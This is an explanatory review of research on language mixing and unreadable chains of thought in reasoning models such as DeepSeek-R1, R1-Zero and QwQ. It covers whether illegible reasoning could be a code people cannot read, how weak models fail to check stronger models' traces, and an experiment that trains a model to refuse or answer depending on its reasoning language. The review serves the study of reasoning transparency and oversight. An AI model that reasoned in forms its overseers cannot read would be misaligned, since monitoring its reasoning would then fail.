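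The rates are also hard to reconcile with the study's other results. The two larger distilled models never switched languages on English problems, yet this one did so in a quarter of its responses before training began and in all of them by the end. Once every response is mixed, GRPO has no single-language responses to reinforce, so training could not have reversed the mixing even if it had stopped being useful. Mixing did become more frequent while the model learned from rewards, but the model had first learned from R1's outputs, so the run doesn't show what RL-only training would do.

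### Forcing the model to use one language

A more direct way to test whether mixing languages helps is to prevent it and see whether accuracy falls. Li and colleagues did this with constrained decoding, which set the probability of every token from the unwanted language to zero at each step. The model could still use mathematical notation.

When QwQ-32B-Preview had to answer the Chinese MATH500 problems only in Chinese, its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%, a net loss of about 28 problems (p = 0.0017 in a paired test). The same constraint improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from China's college entrance examination. The researchers think the model had probably seen most problems of this type in Chinese, so switching to English, usually a sensible default, was a mistake here.

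The model's scores without a language constraint fit this explanation. On MATH500 it did slightly better with English questions than with Chinese ones (92.6% against 90.6%), while on Gaokao Cloze it did better in Chinese (87.7% against 84.3%). So confining the model to Chinese lowered its score on MATH500, where it was weaker in Chinese, and raised its score on Gaokao Cloze, where it was stronger. This suggests a narrower benefit than the study claims. The model may gain from being able to use its better language for a given problem, and alternating between two languages may add nothing.

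Li and colleagues also mention among their limitations that blocking tokens can itself harm performance. If the model is about to write "undefined" and a program blocks it, the model has to continue with a less likely word, and the rest of the solution builds on that word. A useful control would be to block equally probable Chinese words just as often and measure the loss in accuracy. Even a perfect version of the test would use a model that had already learned to switch languages, so it could not show whether a model trained from the start to reason in one language would have ended up less accurate.

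### A probe that decides when to switch

If some language switches help and others hurt, allowing only the helpful ones should improve accuracy. To find them, the researchers took points where the model had switched, and others where it was nearly undecided between languages. They generated the rest of the solution with and without the switch. They counted a switch as beneficial if only the version containing it reached the correct answer, harmful if only the other version did, and neutral if it made no difference.

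On Gaokao Cloze, 2,020 of the 2,670 language switches examined had no effect on the result, 382 were beneficial and 268 were harmful. It is uncertain how many of the other 650 affected the result because of the language. Replacing any word in a long solution can change the reasoning that follows, and sometimes the answer. Replacing a Chinese word with another Chinese word would have shown how often this happens without a change of language.

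The researchers then trained a probe, a small neural network that uses the larger model's internal activations to predict which kind of switch is coming. During generation, it blocked switches it classed as harmful and forced ones it classed as beneficial. Over five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 (standard deviation 1.01) and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze (standard deviation 2.12). The abstract gives only the 2.92-point gain, directly after the MATH500 result for constrained decoding, so readers can easily attribute it to the wrong benchmark.

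These gains amount to very few extra correct answers. The researchers kept a fifth of the problems for testing, about 24 for Gaokao Cloze. Each problem there counts for about four points, so the average gain is less than one extra correct answer. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one version of the probe gained 3.33 points, which is exactly one problem, and another gained nothing.

The probe's decisions raise a further doubt. Li and colleagues scored them by adding a point for each correct intervention and subtracting one for each mistake. On Gaokao Cloze, where accuracy rose most, the average score was almost zero (0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040). Correct and mistaken interventions were therefore about equally common, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to well-chosen switches. The MATH500 result is sounder because the score was small but clearly positive. The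 researchers' reading does have some support on Gaokao Cloze, where about two-thirds of the probe's interventions moved the model toward English, so the gain did not come simply from keeping it in its stronger language.

### The evidence that mixing hurts

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, came to the opposite conclusion, that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability". They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model received rule-based rewards for correct answers and correct format. All the training data were in English, yet Chinese words appeared in the reasoning and gradually became more common. Responses that contained particular foreign words generally had lower rewards than responses that did not, and the researchers recommended a penalty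 for language mixing.

The comparison does not establish that. Responses with the word "recheck" also scored lower, and Xie and colleagues explain this by saying that the word probably signals uncertainty about the answer. A Chinese word might be the same kind of signal. Hard puzzles could produce both more switching and more errors, and an invented example shows how misleading that can be:

| Puzzles | Responses with mixing | Correct, mixed | Correct, one language |
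|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Hard | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 30% | 48% | 67% |

In this example, mixed responses do five points better than unmixed ones at each level of difficulty, but 19 points worse overall because most of them are responses to hard puzzles. Something similar may have happened in *Logic-RL*, since reinforcement learning tends to make habits that lower the reward rarer, and the Chinese words became more frequent. The paper's discussion even considers the possibility that some Chinese tokens help, by putting the model into internal states that lead to higher reward.

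Li and colleagues reject the finding because it comes from a smaller model and one kind of puzzle. Their own tests cover only mathematics, and they tested the interventions on only one model. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) has a broader scope, examining DeepSeek-R1, its distilled versions and other reasoning models, though not R1-Zero, on knights-and-knaves puzzles and on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects in 15 languages. The amount of mixing varied with the language, the difficulty and the subject. Distilled models mixed more than the ordinary models DeepSeek built them from, which is another sign that mixing can come from examples.

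In the same study, forcing models to reason in Latin letters or in Chinese characters improved their accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that models choose their languages well when unrestricted. It does not show that mixing languages is itself harmful, because the restriction may also have moved the reasoning into a language the model handles better, such as English or Chinese.

### Useful strategy or by-product

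Language mixing is most plausibly a useful strategy when a model switches toward a language it handles better. *LANG* (2026), a paper on multilingual reasoning, reports that instructing a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to stay in the question's language raised its language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but cut its accuracy by 11.3%. The Qwen models in the paper were strong in English, so staying in the question's language often kept them from using their best language. If such a model mixes languages to move from a weak one to a strong one, preventing the mixing will lower its accuracy.

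Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, tested this on a much larger scale, with 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned variants. The questions were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. They controlled for differences between models, languages and questions, which removes much of the confounding in the *Logic-RL* comparison. Responses mainly in English had about 54% higher odds of being correct than responses mainly in the language of the question. Among mixed responses, those that used words with the right meaning did better, and those that switched languages very often did worse.

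A more even balance of languages also went with correct answers. This sounds inconsistent with the harm from frequent switching, but the two measures are independent. With two languages in shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the balance is

$$M = \frac{1 - (p_1^2 + p_2^2)}{p_1^2 + p_2^2}.$$

The balance is 1 for an even split and about 0.22 for a split of 90 to 10. The density of switching is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which the two words are in different languages. A trace whose first half is in Swahili and whose second half is in English has a balance of 1 and a density close to zero, because it switches once. These results suggest that such a trace would be more likely to succeed than one that changes language every few words. However, the effects are modest, and density made no significant difference in the researchers' earlier set of 7,000 responses.

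Lin and Jurgens also found that models often switched languages when translating part of the question into a language with more training data, or when quoting the question while reasoning in another language, which may explain the switches. After the researchers fine-tuned models on translation alone, the models' switching became more accurate, and reasoning accuracy in the four languages with the least data rose by 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11). This is better evidence than a correlation that switching helps, but the translation training may also have helped the models understand the questions.

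One argument that language switching is a by-product rather than a strategy is that strengthening a single pattern of internal activity can cause it. *SASFT* (2025), a paper on preventing unwanted switches, identifies a pattern that accompanies Chinese text and artificially strengthens it in 100 samples where the models had not switched to Chinese. The models then began to switch, and the stronger the pattern was made, the more often they did. Strengthening the pattern for English had little effect. A model trained on a lot of Chinese might therefore switch whenever this activity happens to be high, whether or not Chinese suits the problem. The experiment doesn't rule out a strategy, because a useful switch would presumably depend on the same activity.

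If mixing were only a by-product, removing it during training should not hurt performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a small model in which a reward for consistent language removed mixing without hurting performance, though DeepSeek lost some accuracy with a similar reward. The dispute is unresolved, but according to *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), the makers of Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1, two more recent reasoning models, also used such a reward to suppress mixing.

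There is no strong evidence that mixing helps or harms reasoning when, as in R1-Zero, the model has seen both languages in large amounts. The main evidence of a benefit is the loss of 5.6 points on MATH500, which comes from a single model and a method that may itself cause part of the loss. The main evidence of harm is a correlation that the difficulty of the puzzles could explain. The results for languages with less data are more convincing, but they favour reasoning in a strong language and rarely switching, which a model can do while writing text that a reader of that language can follow.

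## Unreadable reasoning in released models

A reasoning trace can also be unreadable because its words make no sense in any language. For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025), Arun Jose graded traces from 14 released models and found that DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsense while working, then gave a readable final answer. When another researcher repeated the R1 part of the experiment on a different company's servers, the nonsense almost disappeared. Jose has since accepted that badly configured servers contaminated his results.

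### Grading the traces

The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Jose removed the multiple-choice answers to make the questions harder. Ten of the 14 models were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two distilled versions of R1.

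GPT-4o graded each trace in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to less legible text. One chemistry question was how many products form when a compound related to benzene reacts with sodium amide. R1's trace began with an ordinary restatement of the problem, which scored 1. In a later chunk, which scored 5, the chemistry was still recognisable, although "Sibelius" appeared in the name of a molecule. A chunk that scored 8 included "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one", and soon afterwards the model reached the answer 2.

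Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. The average score was 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the distilled models. Qwen3 was a special case because its developers had fine-tuned it on clean traces before and after a round of reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller ones trained in the same way, but size explained little of the difference between models from different developers.

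Jose attributes the illegible text to reinforcement learning, mainly because DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote any. But V3's supervised fine-tuning and RLHF could explain why its text was legible, and Jose did not test V3-Base, the model that R1-Zero started from.

The traces usually began legibly and became less legible as they went on. Harder questions produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted the scores for length. The final answers were readable even when the reasoning was garbled.

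This contrast counts against the idea that the models simply lose coherence in long texts, because the final answer comes last. Jose suggests that a model starts close to the readable text it learned from and can move further away as it adds tokens. If so, the end of the reasoning section may cue it to return to the familiar style of a finished answer. The reward could also contribute, because a garbled final answer may count as wrong, while a garbled trace is not directly penalized. Someone who sees only the final answers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

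### The same test on another server

Jose accessed R1 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies that host open models. OpenRouter sent his requests to Targon. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita, and published the results as *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both runs used the first 100 questions, with three samples per question.

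| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (the rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.305 | 2.280 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist considered none of them illegible in any meaningful sense. (For traces scoring 7 or more, Jose's paper gives 29.4%. The 20.3% in the table is what nostalgebraist calculated from the paper's published data.)

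The difference could in principle mean that Novita had altered the model and Targon had not. Hosts often quantize a model, storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, but both companies appear to have used the same 8-bit format. Accuracy is a better reason to trust Novita. On the questions where Jose's traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. If the nonsense produced by Targon's server had been an especially effective way of reasoning, that server should have done better.

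In nostalgebraist's experience, a badly configured server often makes R1 produce what *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* calls "token soup", which looks almost like words picked at random from the whole vocabulary. It can affect final answers as well as traces. Jose's final answers stayed readable, which fits poorly with this. Perhaps the fault is less likely to appear in a short answer, but the rerun did not show what was wrong with Targon's server. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so there is no official version to compare against.

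Jose originally believed that the hosts with readable traces were the ones serving a degraded model. After the rerun, he called the evidence against his R1 results "pretty convincing" and said he should have tested each host's accuracy before relying on it. He also acknowledged complaints that his grader had given inflated scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble in reproducing illegible reasoning with open models, and warns about the limits of using a model as the judge. Scores can differ between grading models, and a grader may mark down Chinese words that make sense in context. Some of what Jose measured may therefore have been ordinary language mixing.

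The rerun covered only R1, so R1-Zero's score of 4.59 has not been checked. If the score is accurate, R1-Zero was much less legible than a properly served R1, which would fit DeepSeek's account of what the later training stages achieved. But the score is not evidence about R1-Zero's training if a similar serving fault affected it. That is hard to rule out, because ARC Prize found little or no incoherence in R1-Zero. Jose thinks his QwQ results depend less on the host, though he is not confident.

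### Cutting a trace where it becomes unreadable

To test whether the unreadable text helped QwQ answer, Jose cut the model's traces at the first chunk with a score of 6 or more. He gave it the part before the cut and closed the reasoning section. He made it answer immediately because, when allowed to keep reasoning, it tended to write at least as much as he had removed.

Jose has described the drop in performance with truncated traces both as a 36% increase in incorrect answers and, in the abstract, as a 53% reduction in accuracy. The two figures probably differ because he graded answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and an answer that drops from correct to partially correct lowers accuracy without adding to the incorrect answers. For example, if 100 full traces had led to 43 correct, 24 partially correct and 33 incorrect answers, and the truncated traces had led to 20, 35 and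 45, accuracy would have fallen by 53% and incorrect answers would have risen by 36%.

This reading assumes that the 53% is a share of the original accuracy, which the abstract doesn't specify. A drop of 53 percentage points is unlikely, because QwQ would originally have had to answer more than half of the questions correctly, and R1 answered only about 40% of the questions in the rerun correctly.

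Jose concluded that the models make some use of the illegible text. But his cut removes everything after the threshold, including any sensible reasoning mixed in with the nonsense. Suppose a trace for the earlier question about the train journey reads, "From 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours, marble marble, plus 35 minutes marble, so 2 h 35 min." Cutting at the first "marble" removes the 35 minutes, so the model may well answer "2 hours" even though the stray words contributed nothing. Jose got similar results with chunks of only 500 characters, so the loss did not come just from large chunks that included legible text before the nonsense began. Smaller chunks still don't preserve sensible reasoning that comes after that point.

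Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce its accuracy even when legibility plays no part. *TRACES* (2026) presents a method for stopping reasoning early to save computation. At its most aggressive setting, Qwen3-8B used 62% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond, and its accuracy fell from 54.5% to 39.9%. Incorrect answers therefore rose by 32%, close to the 36% in Jose's experiment. In relative terms, accuracy fell by only 27%, against 53% in Jose's, and the two studies used different models and different versions of the questions. Still, stopping early could have caused much of the accuracy loss that Jose observed. The effect depends heavily on how early the reasoning stops, since Qwen3-8B lost almost no accuracy at a gentler setting that saved 27% of the tokens.

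In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured where in a reasoning trace a model settles on its answer. They cut the traces of three reasoning models after every sentence, forced an answer each time, and looked for the sentence that most increased the model's confidence. A single sentence usually produced most of the increase. Google's Gemma-4 often reached this point after only 13–23% of its tokens, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The text that followed had little effect on the answer, even when the model appeared to be rechecking its work. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the decisive sentence, gpt-oss-20b still gave its original answer in 95% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers before that point and removed the later text, it did so in only 61%.

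These results suggest why illegibility might appear late in a trace. Once the answer is settled, the remaining text hardly affects the reward, so nothing in training with verifiable rewards would keep it readable. But if QwQ's nonsense had usually begun after that point, cutting it off should have done little harm. Either the nonsense often started while QwQ was still working out its answer, or QwQ settles its answers later than the models that Scalena and colleagues tested. Locating the decisive sentence in QwQ's traces would show which explanation is right.

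Cutting a model's reasoning short does not always lower its accuracy. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) describes GPQA-Diamond questions, asked without answer options as in Jose's test, on which a model became less accurate as it kept reasoning. The loss from truncation is therefore an average over questions that truncation affects differently. A suitable control would cut QwQ's readable traces for the same questions at the same points and compare the losses.

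Another researcher tried something similar, giving QwQ complete traces and asking it to answer repeatedly. The less legible traces led to more correct answers, but the advantage disappeared after controlling for length. This suggests that length explains the advantage, though the result is informal and the researcher never wrote it up in full because of doubts about the grading.

### Artefact, priming or code

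Jose considered three explanations for illegible text. It might be a meaningless artefact of unstable training, it might prime the model for its next step without carrying any content, or it might encode the model's reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

If the unreadable text were a meaningless artefact, removing it should not lower accuracy. Jose rejected this explanation, at least in its strong form, because truncation lowered QwQ's accuracy. But truncation also removes useful reasoning, so this evidence is too weak to rule the explanation out. For R1, the rerun suggests a different kind of artefact, produced by the server rather than by training.

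If the illegible text is a code, it should make reasoning either more accurate or shorter. Greater accuracy is hard to reconcile with the correlation of only 0.061 between legibility and correctness in QwQ's repeated samples, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in correctness. Legible traces did better on some questions and illegible ones on others, but with 100 samples per question, chance alone commonly shifts a correlation by about 0.1 in either direction. These differences therefore do not show that illegible text helped with particular questions.

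The idea that unreadable reasoning is a shorter code is no better supported. *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, examines the traces of DeepSeek V3.2, a later model whose training included a penalty for length. That penalty should make a compact code more likely. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's sentences became clipped and it began to abbreviate the names. But "Dg" takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 when written in full words.

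The essay argues that the model was imitating hurried notes written by people. In one trace, a Chinese phrase contained a wrong character that is pronounced like the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically. The model doesn't type phonetically, so it probably learned such mistakes from human text. However, one passage is a small sample, and V3.2's shorthand is far easier to follow than the nonsense in Jose's examples.

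The traces of OpenAI's o3 are harder to reconcile with the essay's view. They include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which don't resemble anyone's notes. They don't look like compression either, since repeating a word wastes tokens. In the discussion below *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who studied these traces reports that most of the repetition appeared during later safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the traces. o3 had already started to use familiar words in new senses before that stage. If this account is right, a supervised stage made o3's reasoning less readable, whereas DeepSeek intended the supervised stages it added to R1 to make reasoning more readable.

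Jose leans toward priming, sometimes called vestigial reasoning. Suppose a model often writes "marble" and then checks its units. Because every token in a correct output gets the same credit, training will strengthen both, and the model may come to depend on the word as a cue. The word has nothing to do with units, yet deleting it would make the check less likely. Jose also points to work in which models improved when training ignored the 80% of tokens that were most predictable. The tokens that mattered most were those that moved the model from one line of reasoning to another. Strong training might concentrate on these and neglect the words around them, which would then stop making sense.

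Priming would explain why removing the text hurts performance even though legible traces work just as well. But the same pattern would appear if the nonsense did nothing and the cut also removed sensible reasoning. A researcher could test this by deleting only the nonsense words. The edited traces would be unlike anything the model normally writes, which could itself lower accuracy, so the researcher would first need to fine-tune the model on them. One critic of Jose's paper was 90% confident that deleting the nonsense this way would lower performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger loss for models whose traces are as hard to read as o3's, because it can be difficult to tell which words matter. He had wanted to run a similar experiment but never got to it.

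If priming is the right explanation, making traces readable should reduce accuracy only slightly. Jose cites the Claude models as support because they reason legibly and still perform well. These models are less useful as evidence of what reinforcement learning does without intervention. A commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that Anthropic says it applied rewards directly to Claude's traces until recently, and that newer versions learned from the traces of older ones.

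### Whether weaker models can use the traces

When a model grades reasoning traces, the grades depend on its preferences in prose. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used a more practical test by checking whether a much weaker model could solve a problem when given part of a stronger model's trace. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions from the full GPQA set, and logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B.

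For each problem that the stronger model had solved, the weaker one received the first three sentences of the trace, then the first six, and so on, and tried each time to finish the solution. If $\mu(x)$ is its average accuracy after seeing the first $x$ per cent of a trace, and $X$ is the set of percentages tested, the main score is

$$U = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\mu(x).$$

The researchers measure first-order transfer utility, which is high when a trace becomes useful to a weaker model early. If the weaker model is right 20% of the time during the first half of the traces and 80% during the second, the score is 0.5.

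Jose had found R1 and QwQ among the least legible models, but here a later version of R1 ranked third of the 12 and QwQ fourth, behind Kimi-K2-Thinking and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron. On the GPQA questions, the closest match to Jose's, R1 scored 0.633 and QwQ 0.544, compared with 0.503 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Traces full of nonsense would be unlikely to score this well, so the results give some indirect support to the rerun of R1. But the study used only traces that led to correct answers and limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, which would have excluded some of the long, difficult cases in which Jose saw the most illegibility. It also did not include R1-Zero.

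Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models produce some of the least usable traces. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy (81%) but ranked tenth for usability in the results table, though the text puts it eleventh. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 were among both the four most accurate models and the three with the most usable traces. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and the transfer score was only −0.35. Trace length correlated more strongly with the transfer score (0.68). Long traces spell out steps that a weaker model cannot supply for itself, while GPT-OSS-120B's concise traces omit them. Length does not fully explain the ranking, which stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for it (a correlation of 0.73 with the original).

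A trace that helps a weaker model solve a problem may still be hard for that model to check. The researchers asked Phi-3-Mini to judge whether traces were correct, using problems that most of the stronger models had got wrong. It caught 81% of R1's incorrect traces in mathematics. On GPQA, it caught 2.5% of R1's and 25% of GPT-OSS-120B's. The researchers explain that a small model can recheck a calculation but cannot recognise a false claim about chemistry without knowing the chemistry. Making traces more readable would not solve this problem for someone who wants to use a cheap model to supervise a stronger one.

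The study also compared the transfer scores with scores from two reward models trained on preferences. On problems that all 12 models had solved, the transfer scores and reward scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.09 to 0.02 for individual traces). There is therefore little reason to expect that training a model to raise such a reward would make its traces easier for weaker models to use.

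## Training experiments on what causes the drift

Released models differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them rarely isolates a cause. Several groups have instead trained small models and changed one condition at a time. In some of their runs, reinforcement learning switched a model's reasoning almost completely to a language that earned more reward. Nonsensical reasoning was harder to produce and appeared mainly under settings that DeepSeek did not use.

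### A switch from Ukrainian to English

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Collapse*, used GRPO to train three models on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, which GPT-4o had translated into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian. Two of the models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B, are multilingual, and the third, HyperCLOVA-X 1.5B, specialises in Korean. All three had already learned to follow instructions, so these were not RL-only runs. To measure the drift, a program removed formulas from the responses and sorted the remaining words by script.

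| Model | Language of the questions | Accuracy, before and after | Words in that language, before and after | Accuracy on English questions, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 80.1% |
| Llama | Korean | 46.8% → 61.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 80.1% |
| Llama | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 97.9% → 0.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen | Chinese | 62.1% → 63.4% | 92.3% → 92.9% | 73.9% |
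| Qwen | Korean | 38.7% → 42.2% | 98.5% → 96.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% | 73.8% |
| HyperCLOVA-X | Korean | 60.7% → 63.2% | 98.6% → 98.2% | 64.6% |

Llama's switch from Ukrainian to English took about 150 training steps, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. On one problem, it reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right. Before training, Llama was 26 points more accurate on English questions than on Ukrainian ones, so English solutions probably earned more reward and GRPO reinforced them.

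Park and colleagues conclude that the less text a model has seen in a language, the more completely it abandons that language. The table supports this only for Llama. English had an even larger advantage over Ukrainian for Qwen, at 39 points, yet Qwen kept writing in Ukrainian. Llama's gap was wider for Korean than for Ukrainian, but it kept most of its Korean. An advantage for English is evidently not enough to make a model switch. The model must also write some English solutions for GRPO to reinforce, and Qwen may have done so too rarely. Chance may also explain some of the differences, since the table gives only one result for each combination.

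Qwen mostly stopped writing in Korean when the researchers added harder problems and trained it for 2,000 steps. Korean fell to 14.5% of its words on GSM8K and 2.1% on MATH500, while its MATH500 accuracy reached 46.7%. The version trained on GSM8K alone, for only 1,000 steps, wrote 94.3% of its words in Korean on GSM8K and 88.0% on MATH500, and its MATH500 accuracy was 25.7%. At 1,000 steps, the model trained with harder problems still wrote about 89% of its words in Korean on GSM8K and 69% on MATH500. Harder problems seem to have sped up the drift, but longer training may account for much of the drop.

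In another pair of runs, Park and colleagues added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, as DeepSeek had done for R1. Llama then kept reasoning in Ukrainian, but its accuracy rose less. They put the difference at "almost 5 - 10 pp" in one place and at up to about 30% of the accuracy gain in another, which for Ukrainian would be about five percentage points. If the difference was only five points, most of Llama's gain from training did not depend on switching to English.

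The paper also calls the collapse "largely irreversible", which goes beyond its evidence. The researchers gave a distilled version of R1 more GRPO training on Korean problems, and the share of Korean words in its output fell steeply. Correct answers in English would still have earned full reward, so there was little reason to expect the model to return to Korean. A better test would be to train the collapsed Llama model on Ukrainian examples, or to add the language reward after the collapse.

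### A planted link between language and correct answers

Park and colleagues could not control how much better their models did in English, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a difference into a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They used ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles, and put a label, A or B, before each question. They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach Google's Gemma-4-E4B two ways of responding. When it reasoned in English, it answered the questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. When it reasoned in Chinese, it did the opposite. By default, it reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time.

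The researchers then applied GRPO to questions labelled B for 200 steps. They rewarded correct answers and took no account of the language.

| | Chinese reasoning, label B | Correct, label B | Chinese reasoning, label A | Correct, label A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42% | 38% | 40% | 55% |
| After reinforcement learning on B | 97% | 87% | 95% | 11% |

The results are averages over three runs. Even before reinforcement learning, the model answered 88% of the B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese. Using Chinese more often would by itself have raised its accuracy on those questions from about 37% to about 85%. The actual increase was very close to this, so the model improved almost entirely by changing language. The switch to Chinese carried over to questions labelled A, where it led to refusals.

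Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised model with several fixed ways of responding. Let $w_i$ be the probability of response type $i$, $r_i$ its average reward and $\bar R$ the average reward overall. If $w_i = e^{\eta_i} / \sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, training changes the adjustable quantity $\eta_i$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

With two types, the right-hand side for the first type becomes $w_1 w_2 (r_1 - r_2)$, the same expression as $p(1-p)(a-b)$, which described how language mixing could spread.

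With three or more types, if two share the highest reward, the ratio of the more common one to the other grows for as long as worse types remain, because the factor $w_i$ gives a common type larger steps. For example, a model might start out writing correct solutions in English 60% of the time, correct solutions in mixed languages 10% of the time, and wrong solutions 30% of the time. By the time wrong solutions have fallen to about 4%, correct English solutions have risen to about 91% and correct mixed-language ones have fallen to about 5%, although both earn full reward.

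This effect would strengthen a model's usual language and make occasional mixing rarer, so it cannot explain an increase in mixing from a low starting rate. The effect also depends on the simplified model. The paper notes that under a different update rule, the natural gradient, the ratio between two equally good types would stay constant.

The experiment shows that rewarding only the answers can determine which language a model reasons in. It does not show how often this happens without intervention, because the researchers made reasoning in one language almost always lead to right answers and reasoning in the other almost always lead to wrong ones. The difference in accuracy between two languages that a model knows well would normally be much smaller.

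### Why wrong answers can grow longer

A longer trace gives a model more chances to switch languages or lose the thread, so the reason traces grow during training matters for readability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that GRPO itself causes some of the growth. In the version they examine, the objective averages over the tokens in each output before it averages over outputs. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

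$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S_1+\dots+S_G}{G}\right], \qquad S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its token $t$. Before clipping takes effect, each token has a weight proportional to $A_i/L_i$.

If two wrong outputs both have an advantage of −1, and one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the first and −0.001 in the second. Training discourages each token of the longer output only a tenth as strongly, so the model can reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. For correct answers, dividing by length favours short outputs.

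Liu and colleagues' alternative, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each method. Responses became longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing even when the reward improved more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar.

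The bias is a good explanation for long, rambling wrong answers but a weaker one for language mixing, because the extra length appears in outputs that training still discourages, though less strongly. The bias may also not have affected R1-Zero, since the formula DeepSeek gives for that model uses one ratio for the whole output and doesn't divide by length. However, DeepSeek's training code may have differed from the formula. Liu and colleagues found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide by length, although PPO's published objective doesn't.

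They also leave out the KL penalty. They explain that in RLHF the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. A rule that checks an answer is reliable whatever the surrounding text looks like, so the penalty is unnecessary for that purpose. The argument is sound for the accuracy of the reward, but it does not cover readability.

### The effect of the prompt template

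A model can also write badly at the start of training because its prompt doesn't suit it. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen mathematics models before any reinforcement learning and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's mathematics template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

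DeepSeek's template made the larger model fail almost every problem. Given a suitable set of questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% with any of the three prompts. Its measured gain therefore depends on the starting prompt, at about 32 points with DeepSeek's template and about seven with the bare question. A before-and-after comparison of readability could likewise attribute to reinforcement learning a change that comes from the model getting used to its prompt.

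Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included question-and-answer text, because the models answer questions well without a template. If so, many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen started from models that had already been through something close to supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base seems a purer starting point, since without a template it was the least likely of the models they tested to answer a question instead of continuing the text.

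V3-Base sometimes wrote "Aha" or "wait" and reconsidered its work even before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but the responses where it did were not necessarily more accurate. A habit can evidently become more frequent during training without reliably indicating better reasoning.

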